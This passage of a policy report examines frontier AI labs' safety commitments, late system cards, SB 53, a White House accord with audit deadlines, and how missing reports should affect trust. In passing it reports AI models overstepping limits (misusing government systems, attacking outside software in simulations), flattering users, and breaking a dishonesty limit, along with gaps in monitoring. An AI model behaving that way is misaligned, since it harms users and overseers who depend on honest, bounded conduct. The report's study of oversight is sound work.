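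None of these cases had produced a finding or a penalty by early December. The attorney general has never confirmed whether his office looked into the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the most direct test so far of the duty to follow a framework.

If the suits succeed, safety promises could become enforceable much as advertising claims are, including promises that SB 53 doesn't cover, such as those in blog posts and launch announcements. But companies may also publish less if they see a rival's frank statements used against it, since the advocacy groups build much of their case from executives' own warnings about catastrophe. SB 53 limits this problem by making some disclosures compulsory.

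### The White House Accord

The US government has relied on agreements more than laws. Google took part in the government's voluntary testing process before Argon's wider release in October. This kind of process lets officials object before most people get a model, but the company can still release it. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive AI bill, but Congress had not passed it.

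On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

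In October, after Anthropic's models had misused government systems, the administration's AI task force went further and announced that all companies must notify it of incidents immediately and fix the causes. Curi calls this an "industry-wide mandate", but its legal force is unclear. The deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, and the requirement seems to apply however small the harm.

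The accord had no deadlines until December 3. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for standards on internal controls and for board reviews.

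The companies will therefore hire auditors before agreeing on what the auditors should check. That needn't be a mistake, because a good auditor could help write the standards. But an auditor can only measure a company against a set of rules, so if the January standards are vague, the audits will be too.

The accord may be more enforceable than it looks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the task force. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor might be deceiving them under the law the FTC enforces.

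### Would auditors have caught the failures of 2025 and 2026?

An audit checks whether a company did what it said it would do, while an evaluation tests the model itself. In many of the failures at release, a company had not done what it said it would, so auditors with full access could have caught several of them.

| Failure | Would an auditor have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report | Anyone could see this; an auditor could also have found out when the tests finished |
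| Google updated Deep Think a week before publishing new tests | Yes, by comparing the model on sale with the one Google had tested |
| OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment | Yes, but OpenAI had already disclosed it, and the dispute was over what the rule meant |
| OpenAI left some training runs unmonitored before the Hugging Face break-in | Probably, if the audit covered research as well as products |
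| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | No, because the company complied with its new policy |
| OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o | Probably not, because no rule required a test for flattery |
| GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations | No, this took new tests by the UK AI Security Institute |

The unmonitored training runs are the best argument for audits. Outsiders couldn't have discovered them, and OpenAI hadn't considered them among its riskiest activities. An auditor could have asked for a list of every place where models were using tools, then checked whether anyone was monitoring each one. This kind of check is routine in banking and aviation, and it doesn't require the auditor to know more about AI than the company does.

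GPT-5.3-Codex is a harder case for an audit. An auditor would have found that OpenAI had no safeguards report for internal use, and OpenAI would have replied that its framework didn't require one. The audit would have helped only if the auditor could decide what the rule meant, or at least publish a disagreement. The six companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed may hesitate to do either.

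Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Evidence from these releases supports both recommendations. Auditors can't replace people who invent new tests, and neither group can do much about an incident that the company doesn't have to report.

The timing of audits will also matter. An annual audit might not have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring until months after the break-in. To affect a release, an auditor has to confirm before launch that the required tests are finished, that they cover the version going on sale and that the safeguards are switched on. A signed page confirming those three points, with the date of each, would have resolved most of the uncertainty about Deep Think and Argon.

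## How much should these failures lower trust in a lab's safety process?

Outsiders have to judge a lab's safety tests indirectly until someone outside the lab routinely checks them before launch. A missing safety report should lower their confidence that the lab did the testing. It should lower it a lot if labs normally publish promptly, but only a little if every lab publishes late. Evidence showing when the tests were run should restore most of that confidence, while a new promise should restore very little.

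### Why a small broken promise matters

When Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, they warned that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", as The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) points out. Outsiders can read the scores but can't watch the tests, so they have to estimate the company's integrity from the little they can see, including whether it keeps its public promises.

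Publishing a finished report is much easier for a company than delaying a launch. If it doesn't publish the report, it is harder to believe that it will delay a launch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that people need to be able to rely on commitments in unfavourable conditions, "not just when they're easy to make", in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi.

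Lord Browne of Ladyton, one of the British lawmakers who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, also linked late paperwork to later danger. Nolan quotes his warning that if leading companies "treat these commitments as optional", there could be a race to deploy powerful AI without proper safeguards. He was partly worried that other companies would follow Google's example.

Some critics go much further. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, said that AI companies promise expensive safety measures and then "renege as soon as the bill comes due", and that he could recall only one exception.

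Safety commitments do seem to have changed what some labs did. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place for Claude Opus 4, which took a lot of work. Karnofsky describes some of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Staff had to build filters into the production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure that partners selling access to the model ran the same filters. He believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like its policy. He helped run that policy, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he is specific about what it changed. OpenAI later abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished product, over faults it had said could block a launch.

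Small failures don't predict large ones very reliably either. OpenAI published its Deep Research card 23 days after the first users got the tool, but the following year it cancelled a flagship model. In March 2025 the newsletter Transformer compared Anthropic's reporting favourably with Google's, but eleven months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. xAI better fits the idea that small failures predict large ones. It never explained Grok 4's missing report, and within about two months it released a model that broke the company's own limit on dishonesty.

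Breaking an easy promise is stronger evidence about a company than keeping one. A company that would abandon a demanding promise can still keep the easy ones, so publishing reports on time is weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure. A company that breaks an easy promise gains almost nothing by doing so, which suggests that it doesn't take such promises very seriously, or that this one was harder to keep than it looked because the tests weren't finished.

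### Late paperwork and missing tests

Google, OpenAI and an adviser to xAI have all told critics that testing took place even though the report was late. They may well be right. Nobody has shown that any of these companies released a frontier model without safety testing.

But the adviser's statement that xAI had tested Grok 4 didn't answer three questions from Samuel Marks of Anthropic, whom Nolan quotes: which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

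Economists have a reason to treat silence as bad news. Suppose every company knows its own safety score, from 1 to 10, and can prove it at no cost. Companies with a 10 will publish. The public then knows that a silent company has at most a 9, so companies with a 9 will publish too, and so on until only those with the lowest score stay silent.

People don't reason this way as reliably as the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a game where one player chose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough when information was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get that feedback, because the results may appear weeks later or never.

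The game's informed players already had the information and could pass it on, whereas a lab at launch may still be writing its report or removing details that would help an attacker. A late report could reflect either unfinished work or a wish to withhold bad results. Google's late results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, contained both a warning that a company might prefer not to announce at launch and the welcome finding that the model was below every capability threshold. So a late report should make people doubt the tests, but it shouldn't convince them that no tests were done.

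### Do the most open companies get the most criticism?

A company that publishes a 200-page system card gives its critics more to criticize. If people then trust it less than a company that published nothing, every lab has a reason to disclose less. Karnofsky makes the related complaint that the reaction to Anthropic's new policy leaves people "afraid of admitting mistakes".

There is some evidence that disclosing failures exposes a lab to more criticism. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research institute Simula, uses Anthropic's own card to criticise it. The card showed that Mythos 5 had become worse at blocking prompt injection and at handling the risk of self-harm. The researchers objected that Anthropic had reported these declines quietly, under a reassuring headline. If Anthropic had left the results out, the researchers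 would have had much less to criticise.

However, they also checked OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, found similar declines and concluded that the leading labs shared the problem. They mainly objected to the presentation, which Anthropic could fix by moving the bad results to the top of the card. Google and xAI drew some of the harshest criticism in 2025 for publishing too little.

Openness can also help a company's reputation. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) partly because of its relatively strong transparency. Readers can avoid punishing openness by judging the model and the company separately. A bad result in a system card is a reason to trust the model less, but it is also some evidence that the company runs real tests and reports them.

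### When breaking a rule is the right decision

Karnofsky calls rigid commitments "a double-edged sword". A firm rule makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company predicted the future well, but a rule based on bad predictions can force it to spend heavily on something that barely reduces risk. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its wording while ignoring its purpose.

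Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic's security work. The company put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, to protect its model weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure in general.

GovAI's researchers reached a similar view of Anthropic's promise to pause. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They disliked the change to the promise at first, then decided it was better for Anthropic to admit a constraint than to leave in place a commitment it wouldn't follow.

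Several of Anthropic's critics accept much of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable for the broken promise. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing on thezvi that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't undo the harm done by breaking it.

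These positions are compatible, because the new policy could be better and the company's next promise could still be unreliable. A company that had a good excuse for breaking one promise may also have one for breaking the next. Karnofsky himself wrote that scaling policies work partly because it would be "embarrassing to fall short" of a public standard, and that pressure would disappear if nobody thought less of a company for dropping its standards.

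Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, conceded that the company and many of its staff had once made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He thought this showed "pretty poor judgement". But he said Anthropic follows the policies it has in force, and that people should criticise it loudly when it doesn't.

The case against rigid rules is much weaker for reporting deadlines. New research can make a capability threshold obsolete, but it is hard to see how publishing test results on time could make a model less safe, as long as the company removes anything that would help an attacker.

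### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how far a missing report might reasonably move someone's opinion. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a lab fully tested a new model. The observer also believes that a lab launches without a report 10% of the time when it has fully tested a model and 60% of the time when it hasn't.

Out of 1,000 such releases, the lab fully tested 800 models, and 80 of those have no report at launch. It didn't fully test the other 200, and 120 of those have no report. In total, 200 models have no report, and the lab fully tested 80 of them. A missing report therefore lowers the observer's confidence that a model was fully tested from 80% to 40%.

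The lab then publishes a full report that dates the tests to before the release. Suppose labs publish such a report in 70% of the late cases with full testing and 20% of those without it, where the lab might describe partial tests as complete. Of the models with such a report, 56 were fully tested and 24 were not, so confidence that the model was fully tested rises to 70%. If no such report ever appears, that confidence falls to 20%.

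The result changes a good deal if delays become routine. In the right-hand column below, labs that did full testing publish late half the time, and the other assumptions stay the same.

| | Delays are rare | Delays are routine |
|---|---|---|
| Report missing at launch after full testing | 10% | 50% |
| Report missing at launch without full testing | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence if the report is on time | 90% | 83% |
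| Confidence if the report is missing | 40% | 77% |
| Confidence after a late report with early test dates | 70% | 92% |

When delays are routine, a missing report is a very weak warning sign, so a lab can fairly say that its own delay proves little. But a punctual report is also less reassuring. The gap between a punctual report and a missing one shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 6, so outsiders lose most of what they could have learned on launch day.

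The answer depends mainly on how much more often reports are missing when testing was incomplete than when it was complete. If the 60% were 30%, a missing report would lower confidence only to 57%. Nobody knows the real figures, because outsiders rarely learn whether a lab had finished its tests. California's legal deadline should make late reports rarer among labs that finished testing, so a delay in 2026 would be a worse sign than the same delay in 2025.

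Suppose the observer is judging whether a lab routinely tests its models fully. If they treat a second missing report as independent evidence, their confidence falls from 40% to 10%. But the second delay adds much less evidence if one slow publishing team caused both.

### What surveys show about trust

Most Americans distrusted AI companies before these failures. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came between the two surveys.

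The total held steady, but the share without confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Late system cards are unlikely to explain changes in opposite directions.

Other surveys found attitudes getting worse. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened, even as people used AI more. That timing doesn't suggest that the missing reports of spring and summer 2025 did much to damage public trust. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI after two years of warming to it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found rising use and low trust.

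There is less evidence about experts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes wide gaps between experts' and the public's views on jobs, the economy and healthcare, but those questions don't measure confidence in the labs' safety tests.

People want more than voluntary promises. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 89% supported making companies disclose their safety tests and 89% supported independent review before release. AIPI, which campaigns on AI policy, found in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that voters preferred mandatory to voluntary review by nearly three to one. Polls like these can overstate support when the questions don't mention drawbacks such as slower releases.

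No known study isolates the effect of a launch failure on trust. Few people read system cards, and worries about jobs or Grok's antisemitic posts could easily outweigh any effect. A researcher could measure the effect by telling a random half of survey respondents about a late report, then asking all of them how much they trust the company.

### Criticism from rivals and specialists

Grok 4 drew unusually direct criticism from people at competing labs. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to comment on a competitor but "it's not about competition". According to Futurism, he called the situation "completely irresponsible" and complained that xAI had published no system card and no information about dangerous-capability tests.

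A rival's criticism deserves more weight when outsiders can check it. Barak and Marks both worked for companies that would benefit if customers left xAI, and OpenAI had itself released Deep Research before publishing its system card. But anyone could check that Grok 4's card was missing. Marks also pointed to examples of Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed this behavior and changed the model's instructions.

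Specialists without a competing product have doubts too. Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that "we can't trust them completely" to describe the safety of their models (Gioino, 2026). He was thinking mostly of models running inside the labs with safeguards off, and he suggested that published tests may not represent how the labs actually use them, a concern that releasing system cards on time wouldn't resolve.

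These statements show that particular failures lowered trust in the labs somewhat among people who follow them closely. They can't show how common that reaction is, because people who still trust a lab have little reason to say so.

### Repairs that give outsiders new evidence

*AI companies' commitments*, a post from the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, recommends that a lab announce its good actions and demonstrate that it is carrying them out. As the worked example shows, the demonstration matters more, because evidence restores confidence only if a lab that had skipped the tests would have trouble producing it.

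| Repair | Could a lab that skipped the tests do the same? |
|---|---|
| Promise to publish on time in future | Yes, easily |
| Publish a full report without test dates | Yes, by running the tests after launch |
| Publish the date each test finished | Only by giving false or misleading dates |
| Have named outside testers confirm what they tested and when | Only if the testers went along with it |
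| Give independent teams quick access to the released model | Yes, but they could find problems the lab had missed |

The timing of a test can change what a statement about it means. Google answered the British lawmakers by citing the UK AI Security Institute's checks, but it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March 2025 release. Both statements can be true, but readers need the second to know that the institute's tests couldn't have informed the decision to launch.

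Anthropic's new policy includes a list of safety goals, which are mostly promises, and Risk Reports, which give outsiders an argument they can examine. Anthropic also has a third party check each year whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. GovAI notes that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It suggests that Anthropic commit to working with outside reviewers, which would encourage more organisations to offer such reviews. GovAI expects trust to return only if the company follows through.

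Outsiders can more easily decide how much to lower their trust in a lab if they say in advance what would change their minds. On thezvi, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period even though doing so significantly hurts the company.
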